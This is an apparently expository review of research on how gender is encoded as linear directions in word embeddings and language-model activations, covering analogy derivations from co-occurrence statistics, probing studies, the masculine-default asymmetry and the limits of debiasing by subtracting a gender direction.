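Real corpora are full of such discrepancies. "Hive" occurs near "queen" but rarely near "king", and no similar word separates "woman" from "man". In their later paper on gender associations, Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the offset from "policeman" to "policewoman" may differ from the one between "man" and "woman". In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) examine many kinds of analogies and report that offsets for the same relation tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though they are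 more parallel than offsets from mismatched pairs. Real text therefore only partly meets the derivation's ideal conditions. Combining ten pairs into one principal component helps because the pairs largely share the contrast between masculine and feminine contexts, while a quirk of a single word, such as the use of "man" as a verb, affects only the pair that contains it.

The derivation also explains what an ordinary word's gender score measures. If the context vectors are a scaled copy of the word vectors, the dot product of "nurse" with woman − man is proportional to the log of how much more often "nurse" occurs near "woman" than near "man". Ethayarajh and colleagues used this relation to compare scores in a skip-gram embedding with the counts in its training text. On average, training did not make most words more gendered than they were in the text, but it exaggerated the gender association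 of stereotyped words such as "nurse" and words gendered by definition such as "queen".

### Conditions for an exact analogy

The main theorem in Ethayarajh and colleagues' 2018 paper replaces the ratio condition, which covers the whole vocabulary, with conditions on the four words themselves. It uses a quantity they call co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x,y) = PMI(x,y) + log p(x,y)

Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as csPMI rises, so statements about csPMI are statements about distances. For man, woman, king and queen to form a parallelogram, three things must hold:

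- csPMI is the same for king/queen as for man/woman.
- csPMI is the same for king/man as for queen/woman.
- The four words' rows in the table of PMI values lie in one plane.

The two equalities make opposite sides of the figure equally long. This is necessary for a parallelogram but not sufficient, because a bow-tie shape in a plane also has opposite sides of equal length. The proof about ratios doesn't have this gap.

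The theorem makes three demanding assumptions: the fit is exact, every word has the same probability of occurring near itself, and the context vectors are a scaled copy of the word vectors. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) objects that a typical embedding has far too few dimensions for an exact fit, and that the scaled-copy assumption would make every word's PMI with itself positive, when in real corpora some of these values are negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that idealised conditions can still explain something, and their measurements give moderate support. Across random word pairs, the correlation between squared distance and negative csPMI is 0.50, so csPMI accounts for about a quarter of the variation in squared distance.

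Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, avoid both of the disputed assumptions. They start from places in the text where two words occur together. If "king" and "woman" occur independently of each other, both overall and among the neighbours of c, then

log [p(c|king, woman) / p(c)] = PMI(king,c) + PMI(woman,c)

The same equation holds for "queen" and "man". Suppose the words near "king" and "woman" together have the same distribution as the words near "queen" and "man" together. Allen and Hospedales then say that one pair paraphrases the other. The two sums are equal for every c, and rearranging them gives queen − king = woman − man in PMI values. To extend this result to the embedding, they need only assume that the step from PMI values to word vectors roughly preserves addition.

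Real words aren't independent, and the paraphrase is never perfect, so Allen and Hospedales write out the error terms. One measures how far the pair "king" and "woman" is from paraphrasing the pair "queen" and "man". The others measure dependence between the words within each pair, and these can cancel if the dependence is about the same in both pairs.

Fournier and Dunbar tested the account on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, counting words as neighbours if they fell within a window of five. Only 16% of the word pairs that the explanation requires, such as king and woman, occurred together in a window. For each pair that did, they ranked the 100 million pairs that the 10,000 most common words can form by how closely their surroundings matched those of the original pair. The supposed paraphrase usually ranked millions of places down. The dependence errors were several times larger than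 the paraphrase errors.

A corpus this small gives rough estimates for three-word combinations, and some of the error must be sampling noise. But word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same window solved analogies about as well as expected, and they can't have learned this from combinations that the text doesn't contain. The algebra in *Analogies Explained* is correct, but paraphrasing doesn't seem to be why analogies work.

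### Words as bundles of attributes

None of these proofs explains why ordinary text should have such regular ratios. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the ratios from the assumption that each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not royal, and that each attribute affects which words appear near it independently of the others.

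In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common, and a number s between 0 and 1 gives the attribute's strength. Two words that share a value occur together 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that differ occur together 1 − s times as often. The model multiplies these factors over all attributes. With s = 0.6 for gender, "she" occurs near "queen" 1.6/0.4 = 4 times as often as near "king", because the factors for all other attributes, including royalty, are the same for both words and cancel. The ratio for woman/man is also 4, so the model reproduces the ratios for "she" in the table above.

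Taking logs turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. Each attribute then has an axis of its own in the embedding, at right angles to the others, and changing a word from masculine to feminine moves it a fixed distance along the gender axis. Korchinski and colleagues prove that analogies hold exactly in this case, whatever the strengths. From their formulas, the length of the step works out as

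2√γ, where γ = ½ log [(1 + s) / (1 − s)]

The step is 1.67 long for s = 0.6 and 0.63 long for s = 0.1. What people think of the attribute affects the step's length only by changing which words they put near each other. An embedding with too few dimensions for all the attributes keeps the longest steps and drops the rest.

Without the logarithm, the program builds vectors from the raw ratios p(w,c) / (p(w)·p(c)), and extra axes appear for combinations of attributes, such as being both feminine and royal. These axes can spoil the analogies as the number of dimensions grows. When Korchinski and colleagues compared the two versions on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the log version solved more analogies, and its accuracy levelled off at high dimensions.

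No language has a word for every combination of attributes, so the researchers simulated a vocabulary with 12 attributes, kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the counts. Analogies still worked very well once the embedding had at least 12 dimensions.

In 2020 Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found that analogies survive the removal of text in which paired words such as "king" and "queen" occur together. Korchinski and colleagues set the co-occurrence counts of such pairs to zero in the Wikipedia data, one type of analogy at a time, and accuracy fell very little. Their model predicts this. With d attributes there are 2^d words and 4^d entries in the co-occurrence table, and the removal changes only 2^d of those entries, leaving the counts for "queen" with all the other words unchanged.

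This result is hard to reconcile with the csPMI explanation. One of the csPMI conditions concerns how often "king" and "queen" occur near each other, but the analogy still holds when they never do. The words' relations with the rest of the vocabulary seem to matter much more.

The attribute model leaves out a good deal, including words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies, both of which Korchinski and colleagues mention. Its yes-or-no format is also a problem for gender, because it makes "crown" and "nurse" either masculine or feminine. Korchinski and colleagues say that attributes with more than two values are a straightforward extension. The independence assumption is harder to relax. The reigning queen in the example above breaks it, because being feminine then has a different effect on royal words than on others.

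### How much text the pattern needs

A ratio can be the same for two word pairs in principle and still be impossible to estimate from a handful of sentences. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the difference between the dot products in a skip-gram embedding and the PMI values they should equal, and found that it varies less for word pairs that occur together often. They also compared the frequency of word pairs in Wikipedia with accuracy on the standard analogy test:

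| Type of analogy | Median co-occurrences of the pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Nationality adjectives | 3,147 | 91.8% |
| Family words (mostly gendered pairs) | 1,855 | 83.6% |
| Singular and plural nouns | 342.5 | 87.7% |
| Comparatives | 194.5 | 87.2% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 46 | 50.0% |
| Countries and currencies | 19 | 9.2% |

Frequency isn't the only factor in analogy accuracy, since plurals and comparatives do better than family words despite far fewer co-occurrences. Accuracy also tends to be lower where csPMI varies more from pair to pair (a correlation of −0.70 across 14 types of analogy), and csPMI varies about five times as much among gendered family pairs as among plurals.

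Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in transformers, using factual relations such as country and capital, or musician and instrument. For each relation, they took the activation of the subject, say "Miles Davis", at a middle layer and approximated the model's computation from there to its final activation with a linear map plus a constant. Eight examples were enough to fit the map. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and measured what they call causality, the proportion of edits that changed the model's answer to the intended one, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar".

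Causality was strongly correlated with how often subject and object occurred together in the training text (0.82 in OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public). The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Snapshots taken during OLMo's training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, showed the same pattern, with causality depending on how often the words had occurred together by then rather than on the length of training.

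A model can state rare facts correctly without representing them linearly in this sense. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality for that relation was only 44%, and a star and its constellation appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

Applying this to gender takes some extrapolation. Merullo and colleagues didn't vary the frequencies, so something else about common relations could explain the correlation. They left out gender associations because "pilot" doesn't determine "man" the way "France" determines "Paris". Their linear map is also a whole matrix for each relation, which is a looser requirement than one shared direction. Still, if a linear relation needs roughly a few thousand co-occurrences, common words for women and men must easily appear that often with "she" and "he".

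### Next-token prediction

Let h be a transformer's final activation. A function named softmax converts the dot products of h with the output vectors into probabilities in such a way that

(queen − king)·h = log [p(queen | text so far) / p(king | text so far)]

where "queen" and "king" on the left are output vectors. This has the same form as the skip-gram result, with the whole preceding text in place of a single neighbour. If every text favours "queen" over "king" by exactly as much as it favours "actress" over "actor", and the activations span the space, the two output offsets are identical.

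Real corpora don't fit this pattern exactly. For example, "actress" is common in film reviews that would never mention a queen. According to Merullo and colleagues' summary, a 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues on the origins of linear representations proves that a condition on matching log-odds encourages such representations, and that gradient descent encourages them even when the condition fails. Gradient descent trains the model by changing its numbers in small steps that reduce the prediction error. Many settings of these numbers may predict the text equally well, and gradient descent's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is called its implicit bias.

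A single training step illustrates how such a bias could arise. Suppose the offset queen − king starts at zero and the two words are equally common. The first step moves the offset along the average activation of texts that continue with "queen" minus the average for texts that continue with "king". If the average activations for "actress" and "actor" differ in the same way, the offset actress − actor starts growing in the same direction as queen − king, even though the exact odds differ. This is only a sketch, because the activations also change during training.

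*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. The analysis uses a simplified model of training, so it makes a gender direction in a real transformer plausible but does not prove that there must be one. The equation above also covers only the final activation and the output table. It does not explain the middle layers, where Merullo and colleagues took their subjects' activations.

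### Patterns that random concepts also show

Some geometric findings about language models would appear even if training had taught the model nothing. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique published as a blog post, argues that this is true of findings in two papers by Park and colleagues, one on the linear representation hypothesis and a later one on categories and hierarchies. Park and colleagues had reported right angles between related concepts (for example, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal"). They had also reported that categories such as kinds of animal form the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron.

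The critics reran the code on made-up categories, including one with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and got the same right angles and polytopes. The results were the same when they replaced the model's output vectors with random ones. Words for joy also had values close to zero along the axis for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative values.

The near-right angles come partly from the inner product that Park and colleagues use, which rescales the output vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and so pushes them towards right angles with each other. High dimensionality explains much of the rest, because the typical cosine between random vectors shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions. Polytopes arise just as easily. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random point almost never falls inside the figure formed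 by a few others, so nearly any set of concepts will look like the corners of a polytope.

The objection is convincing against using right angles and polytopes as evidence of what a model has learned. Under this inner product, we'd expect gender to be nearly perpendicular to the difference between English and French by default. But the objection doesn't affect the derivation from PMI or the claim that gender offsets are parallel. With random vectors, queen − king and woman − man would be nearly perpendicular, so the objection makes a shared direction harder to attribute to chance. Dev and Phillips's control supports this for static embeddings, since random word pairs gave no dominant direction.

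### Which attributes get a direction

This suggests that any attribute should produce a roughly straight direction if it comes up often in text and changes which words appear around a given word in much the same way, whatever else that word means. Gender isn't special in this respect. Grammatical number and nationality do better than family words in the analogy table, but that doesn't show that plurals matter more to society than gender. A straight direction indicates that an attribute combines freely with others, and its length, in the attribute model, measures how strongly the attribute affects which words appear together.

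In English, gender has an unusually strong and uniform effect on the surrounding words. A writer who mentions a person twice normally uses "he" or "she" the second time, whether the person is a monarch, an aunt or a plumber. These pronouns are among the most common words in the language, and their frequencies differ between the contexts of "queen" and "king" in much the same way as between those of "actress" and "actor". Studying languages without gendered pronouns can help show how much of the direction depends on them.

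The mathematics would work equally well for an invented category. If English had separate pronouns for left-handed and right-handed people, along with matching pairs of nouns, word2vec would presumably learn a handedness direction about as straight as the one for gender. That direction would exist because of the grammar rather than because handedness is a real bodily difference, so assigning the same pronouns by lottery at birth would also produce a direction.

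## Reading gender from transformer activations

A transformer computes a new activation for "nurse" in every sentence and at every layer, so researchers have no single vector to project onto a gender direction. They have to decide whether to use these activations or the fixed output table. If they use activations, they also have to choose the sentences, the layer and, when the model splits a word into several tokens, a way to combine the tokens' activations. Studies that make different choices can reach different conclusions about the same model.

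### ELMo and BERT

Researchers first faced these choices with ELMo, a 2018 model that is not a transformer but also gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) points out that ELMo's first layer is a look-up table. The difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" is enough to find a strong gender subspace there, as in GloVe. The higher layers mix in the rest of the sentence.

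*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) measured how the gender of the surrounding sentence changes ELMo's vector for an occupation word. The researchers took 400 sentences with at least one gendered word, swapped the gender ("he" for "she" and so on), and subtracted the occupation word's vector in one version from its vector in the other. A static embedding would give a difference of zero. ELMo's differences had two main principal components. One seemed to follow the gender of the person in the sentence and the other the gender association of the occupation itself, which a static vector for "secretary" can't separate.

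Another early study, *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019), applied the DirectBias measure to ELMo and found a smaller component along the gender direction than in standard word embeddings. But a measure built on one direction will miss any part of the gender contrast that context puts on a second direction, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that ELMo holds less information about gender.

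BERT, a transformer trained to predict hidden words, soon became a common test case. In 2021, Kaneko and Bollegala fitted a separate gender direction at each of its layers.

### A gender direction among output words

Park and colleagues avoid the problem of context by starting with the output table. In their definition, a concept has an output direction if, for every pair of words that differ only in that concept, the difference between their output vectors is a positive multiple of the same vector. The multiple must be positive so that queen − king and woman − man point the same way, which the principal-component method doesn't require. To estimate the direction, they average the differences over the pairs and rescale the result to length 1.

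Length and angle depend on the inner product, and training doesn't determine the ordinary one. Park and colleagues instead use what they call a causal inner product:

⟨x, y⟩ = x′Σ⁻¹y

Here x′ is x as a row, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction across the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two dimensions, with variance 4 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second and no correlation between them. Let the gender direction be (2, 1) and the English–French direction be (2, −1). Their ordinary dot product is 4 − 1 = 3, and their cosine is 0.6. The causal inner product divides each axis's contribution by the variance on that axis, so it equals 4/4 − 1/1 = 0, and the two concepts are at right angles.

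The formula follows from the assumption that concepts such as language and gender are nearly independent across the model's vocabulary. If we draw a word at random from the model's token list, knowing that it is French barely helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues show that any inner product that puts such independent concepts at right angles must have a particular relation to Σ. They choose the simplest of the many inner products that meet this condition. This inner product also solves the problem of stretching and shearing, because multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix changes Σ in a way that exactly cancels the change in x and y.

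Park and colleagues tested the definition on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts, including plurals, verb endings, countries and capitals, English and French, and male and female. They could use only words that are single tokens, which left 11 male/female pairs. These include actor/actress, but no pair contains "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess".

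For each pair, they estimated the direction from the other pairs of the same concept and projected the held-out pair onto it. For comparison, they also projected 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, including male/female, the held-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than the random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus/seats.

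This is a better test than the 60.5% share of variance in the news embedding because it leaves out each pair in turn, so no pair helps create the direction it is tested against. But verb endings and the colours of things (ant/black) also passed, so passing doesn't set gender apart. Eleven pairs is also a small sample.

As Park and colleagues intended, the causal inner product made most of the 27 directions nearly perpendicular, except within related groups such as verb forms. The ordinary dot product gave similar results in LLaMA-2, which surprised the researchers, but not in the smaller Gemma-2B.

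They also tested whether output directions can be used to detect a concept in ordinary text, but only for languages. The French–Spanish direction separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, and the male–female direction didn't. The experiment didn't test whether the male–female direction separates texts about women from texts about men. The method also covers only the last layer.

Some of these researchers have since changed their view of the geometry. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that the natural way to compare activations is information geometry, which measures distance by how much the output probabilities change. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, found no practical advantage for the causal inner product when they used it to carry concept directions from one language to another in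 17 models. It beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons. When they kept the variances in Σ but randomized their directions, it won 51.0%.

### Is gender prominent in the activations?

Acharya and colleagues also found that the activation directions for the same 27 concepts tend to lie where the output vectors vary little. They gave each model single words without any sentence, recorded the final-layer activations and averaged the differences within each concept's pairs to get a concept vector. They then ranked the directions in the space from the highest variance among output vectors to the lowest, and counted how many they needed to cover half of the concept vector's squared length. On average, those directions held 92.6% of the vocabulary's variance, compared with 75.8% for a random vector.

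The pattern varies more between models than the averages suggest. In Llama-3.2-3B the concept vectors were no different from random ones on this measure, and in Llama-3.2-1B and OLMoE they reached the halfway point sooner. The subtraction itself might also cause the effect, because it cancels whatever the two words have in common. To rule this out, Acharya and colleagues used linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which don't rely on subtraction. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break an activation down into a few "features" from a large learned set.

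Both methods scored below zero on an index where negative values mean a lean towards low-variance directions. The autoencoder features scored between −0.19 and −0.28, and the probes between −0.17 and −0.19. But random vectors also scored between −0.16 and −0.21 in the nine Qwen models for which the paper lists a baseline. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe directions scored −0.185 and random vectors −0.175. These checks therefore support the result more weakly than the tiny p-values suggest.

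Differences between output vectors showed the opposite pattern. In the four models tested, the differences for concept pairs such as king/queen leaned towards high-variance directions (0.05 to 0.10 on the index), while those for random token pairs leaned slightly towards low-variance directions (about −0.10).

Park and colleagues convert an output direction g into an activation direction by computing Σ⁻¹g, which shrinks the high-variance components relative to the low-variance ones. In the two-dimensional example, (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), and the share of its squared length on the high-variance axis falls from 80% to 20%. If their theory is roughly right, we should expect this contrast, with a concept prominent among the output words and inconspicuous in the activations.

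Whether gender is salient in a language model depends on what it is measured against. Contrasts such as gender stand out in the output table but not in the activations when measured against the variance of the output vocabulary. Gender isn't unusual in this, since the group of meaning-related concepts that includes male/female didn't differ significantly from verb forms. The evidence linking parts of speech to the prominent directions is slightly stronger. A part-of-speech classifier did better with the highest-variance tenth of directions than with the lowest in six of eight models, though only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

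Acharya and colleagues ranked directions by the variance of the output vectors, but activations could vary a great deal along a direction where output vectors vary little. These results therefore don't show that gender has a small effect on activations. A researcher who looks only at the top few principal components of the output table may overlook a direction that a probe can easily read.

### Gender during training

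Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tracked a gender direction as a model learned. They trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words, and saved copies along the way. From each copy they collected final-layer activations for up to 200 occurrences of each word in a list of 60 gendered pairs, such as koning/koningin (king/queen), leaving out "zij" because it means both "she" and "they". A support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, was trained to separate feminine from masculine words, and its weights served as the gender direction. Klein and colleagues tested it on words it had not seen in training, so it couldn't succeed by memorising that "koningin" is feminine.

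Accuracy started at chance (50%), exceeded 68% by the end of the second pass through the books and levelled off just above 92% after about 20 passes. The model's error on its main task, filling in hidden words, also dropped suddenly between passes 16 and 20. Gender thus became readable at about the time the model got better at Dutch in general. An earlier study of an English recurrent network found a faster rise, with a peak by the third pass. Because each copy of the model has its own classifier, the accuracy curve doesn't show whether the direction stayed the same.

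No single number in the activation stores gender. A classifier given only number 211 of the 768 reached 77% accuracy, but removing that number left the full classifier's accuracy above 92%. This doesn't show that gender occupies many directions, though Klein and colleagues take it as support for that view. One direction can have components on all 768 numbers, just as the gender direction in word2vec is spread across every dimension. Testing whether other classifiers could fit equally well requires removing the direction and training again.

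The second half of the study tested whether context can change the score of a profession. Klein and colleagues built 5,148 short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and projected the profession word onto the direction. They counted a profession as stereotypically female if women hold more than half of the jobs in Dutch employment statistics. Dutch professions usually have an unmarked form that can refer to anyone, and some also have a feminine form. The table, calculated from their accuracy figures, gives the share of sentences in which the profession word had a feminine score:

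| Profession word | The subject is a man | The subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked form, mostly male profession (directeur) | 7% | 9% |
| Unmarked form, mostly female profession (verpleger) | 60% | 60% |
| Feminine form, mostly male profession (directrice) | not tested | 83% |
| Feminine form, mostly female profession (verpleegster) | not tested | 97% |

The form of the word made a large difference, but the subject of the sentence made almost none. "Directeur" (director) nearly always came out as masculine and "verpleger" (nurse) more often as feminine, whoever the sentence was about.

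Klein and colleagues conclude that explicit gender cues have little effect on the model, but their results have other possible explanations. The percentages reflect only whether a score is above or below zero, so they would not change if "zij" made the score for "loodgieter" more feminine without crossing zero. The direction also comes from inherently gendered words, several of them with suffixes (koningin, prinses, barones), so it may partly detect the suffix. If BERT stores the gender of a particular plumber along a different direction, as the two components in ELMo suggest it might, this classifier would miss it. They acknowledge that their direction mixes word form with stereotype, and that the final layer may not be the best place to separate the two.

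Their use of natural text may also have added noise. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) looked for the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns in Romance languages. Fixed sentence templates gave better directions than natural text, which adds unrelated meaning to the nouns. Subtracting the average activation for one gender from the average for the other also worked better overall than a support vector machine.

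### The masculine default

Several findings suggest that masculine is closer to a default and that feminine requires something extra. A line from "she" to "he" would not show this asymmetry, because it suggests that the two are mirror images.

The most direct example is a small experiment in the blog post *Micro-experiment*. Its pseudonymous author, eggsyntax, gave Gemma-2-2B the openings "John was a young" and "Mary was a young", and the most likely next words were "man" and "woman" respectively. The author then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature inside the model contributes to a particular output. Among features with a sizeable positive effect, those related to gender supplied 73.8% of the support for "woman" but only 28.8% of the support for "man". In absolute terms, gender features contributed 2.4 times as much to "woman" as to "man". The author found that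 steering the features also pointed to a masculine default.

The rest of the support for "man" came from features such as those for youth and people in general. This fits the habit of marking gender only for women, as in "female politician", which would make a specifically masculine signal less necessary. But the result comes from one pair of sentences in one model, and eggsyntax isn't sure that the percentage is the best measure. "Young man" may just be the more familiar phrase. The author also tried German, French and Spanish, but advised readers to disregard those results because the test sentences revealed the gender.

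Larger studies found related asymmetries. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) identified individual neurons involved in gendered wording. On one dataset, Qwen 2.5 had a much larger set of feminine neurons, while Llama 3.1 had few gender neurons of any kind, so the size of the asymmetry seems to depend on the model.

Klein and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of the 768 numbers in their Dutch BERT's activations. Many of these classifiers correctly labelled most of the masculine words, but the rate for feminine words ranged from under 10% in the lowest group to 74% in the highest. They infer that masculine information is spread across many of the numbers and feminine information is concentrated in fewer. Some of this difference could come from classifiers that favour one label, since a classifier that labelled every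 word masculine would get all the masculine words right and all the feminine ones wrong.

The scores of "women" and "men" in the news embedding showed a similar asymmetry. This doesn't rule out a gender direction, because woman − man is the same vector whether something is added for "woman" or subtracted for "man". But it does mean that a word without any gender marking may well score close to "man".

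### What a probe's score depends on

The same probe on the same model can score almost perfectly or barely above chance, depending on the test sentences. Hai and Li (2026) describe this in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen feminine text gets a higher feminine score than a randomly chosen masculine one. AUC is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing.

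Suppose that only a share α of the texts contains any sign of gender, and that the probe reads those signs perfectly. If at least one of the two texts has a sign, the probe puts them in the right order. If neither does, which happens with probability (1 − α)², it can only guess and is wrong half the time. The best possible score is therefore

AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

The AUC is 1 if every sentence contains "he" or "she", but at most 0.755 if seven sentences in ten have no sign of gender, even with the same model. The full formula in Hai and Li also allows for a probe that sometimes misclassifies the signs. They tested the formula on six open models, where sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" gave an AUC of about 1.

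A high score is weak evidence of salience, because even a small gender component can separate the two groups perfectly if it is larger than the noise along that direction. A low score is also hard to interpret. Hai and Li show that the smallest α an audit can reliably detect falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many sentences. When a small study finds nothing, they recommend calling the study underpowered rather than the model unbiased.

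The choice of texts probably matters in *It's How You Ask*, by Van Koevering and Field (2026). They took requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from real conversations with chatbots and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and uses of "we", all of which earlier research associates with women, and the other was more direct. They then added an instruction to sign off with one of 20 common men's or women's names.

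Linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to identify either the style or the gender of the name from activations averaged over the whole prompt:

| What the probe reads | Peak accuracy | Peak layer (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 98.8% | 5 |
| Gender of the sign-off name | 71.7% | 5 |

In most later layers, accuracy for the names was between 61% and 68%. Averaging activations across the prompt may explain much of the gap between names and writing style. A writing style affects words throughout the prompt, while a name takes up only a token or two, so most of the averaged vector comes from other tokens. A probe on the name's own activation might do much better. With only 20 names, though, a probe could score above chance by learning individual names, unless the researchers keep the test names out of its training data.

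The 98.8% figure also calls for caution, because a probe can detect hedges and tag questions even if the activations don't represent gender. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat writing style as a proxy for the user's gender, partly because both signals peak at layer 5. But unrelated signals can peak at the same layer, and Van Koevering and Field themselves infer from the lack of interaction between these two that they lie in largely perpendicular subspaces.

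### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe could identify the gender of the name with accuracy well above chance, but Van Koevering and Field found that the name's gender had no significant effect on the length, vocabulary, readability, formality or similar properties of the model's responses. The style of the request did have an effect, and the style associated with women led to simpler and less formal replies.

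A probe can read gender from a transformer's activations even if the model doesn't use what the probe reads, because the probe and the model's later layers read the activations independently. Suppose that gender affects two numbers in an activation and that every later layer multiplies the second by zero. A probe can read gender perfectly from the second number, though that number has no effect on the output. Training a more accurate probe wouldn't reveal that the model ignores it.

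A successful probe also does not show which layer produced the information it reads. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, so information that enters early can remain readable much later. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) trained small non-linear probes to predict whether a model would choose a stereotyped answer to a question about gender. The attention heads (the parts that move information between words) linked to biased answers were clustered in particular layers, but the probes also did well in layers with little of this activity. They failed only in some of the earliest layers.

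Searches for individual components also point to different layers. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* places most gender neurons in early layers but reports that competing methods find more in later ones. eggsyntax found most of the gender features in the last four to six of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. These results don't necessarily conflict, since recognising that "Mary" is a woman's name and choosing "woman" as the next word are different steps.

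The lack of an effect from names apparently concerns GPT-4, which Van Koevering and Field used for their output results unless they state otherwise, while the probe used Llama's activations. They also measured only a few properties of the text. A model could use the gender of a name for other purposes, such as choosing "he" or "she" when it later refers to the sender, without changing the formality of the email.

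## Removing or changing the direction: experiments on word vectors and transformers

A probe can detect gender information that a model never uses, so researchers also remove or change the gender direction and observe the effect. If a classifier can still tell feminine words from masculine ones after they remove the direction, the direction didn't hold all of the gender information.

### Subtracting the gender component

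In a static embedding, removal takes one line of arithmetic. If w is a word's vector and g is the gender direction, the new vector is

w′ = w − (w·g)g

In the earlier drawing, where g is (0, 1), subtracting the component along g moves "queen" from (4, 1) to (4, 0) and "king" from (4, −1) to the same point. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep such words distinct, so they subtracted the component only from words that aren't gendered by definition, such as "nurse". They then adjusted pairs like guy/gal so that the two words differ only along g and have components of equal size and opposite sign along it. "Nurse", which no longer has a component along g, is then equally similar to both.

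Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information survives this treatment. They also tested GN-GloVe, whose developers tried to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector during training, so that users could drop that number. Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition, then took the remaining words with the most extreme projections onto he − she in the original embedding and labelled them feminine or masculine accordingly.

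Gonen and Goldberg ran three tests. First, they used a program to sort 1,000 of the words into two clusters without using the labels. Second, they used 1,000 labelled words to train a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, then used it to label 4,000 others. Third, they counted the masculine words among each profession's nearest neighbours and compared the count with the profession's original gender score.

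| Test | word2vec | word2vec after removal | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of neighbour count with original score | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

These results make sense once we work out how little the subtraction changes. For two words w and v,

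w′·v′ = w·v − (w·g)(v·g)

Removing the gender direction lowers the dot product of two occupations by only 0.0064 if each scores 0.08 on that direction, the average size Bolukbasi and colleagues found. If two words each score 0.3, their dot product falls by 0.09. Afterward, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that g measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it, and that subtracting g mostly hides the bias. They rightly warn that a program that sorts job applications could learn to favour words common in men's CVs without using g.

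Some of what the classifier recovers may not be gender. The most masculine words in the news embedding include "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and the most feminine include "bra" and "breastfeeding". Sports words appear in the same articles, so they would cluster together even if sports reports covered women as often as men. The tests show that a word's topic predicts the gender score it had before the direction was subtracted. This is because gender and topic are correlated in the news, which subtracting one direction can't change.

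### What association tests pick up

In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) computed principal components from gendered word pairs in GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings, then varied how many they removed. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance among the pair differences, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. When they subtracted only the first component, the average gender score of neutral words fell almost to zero in all three embeddings. Subtracting more components barely changed the score further.

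The drop to zero mostly follows from arithmetic. If the direction used for scoring is the one just removed, then w′·g = w·g − w·g = 0 for every word. The same would happen if g were a direction unrelated to gender.

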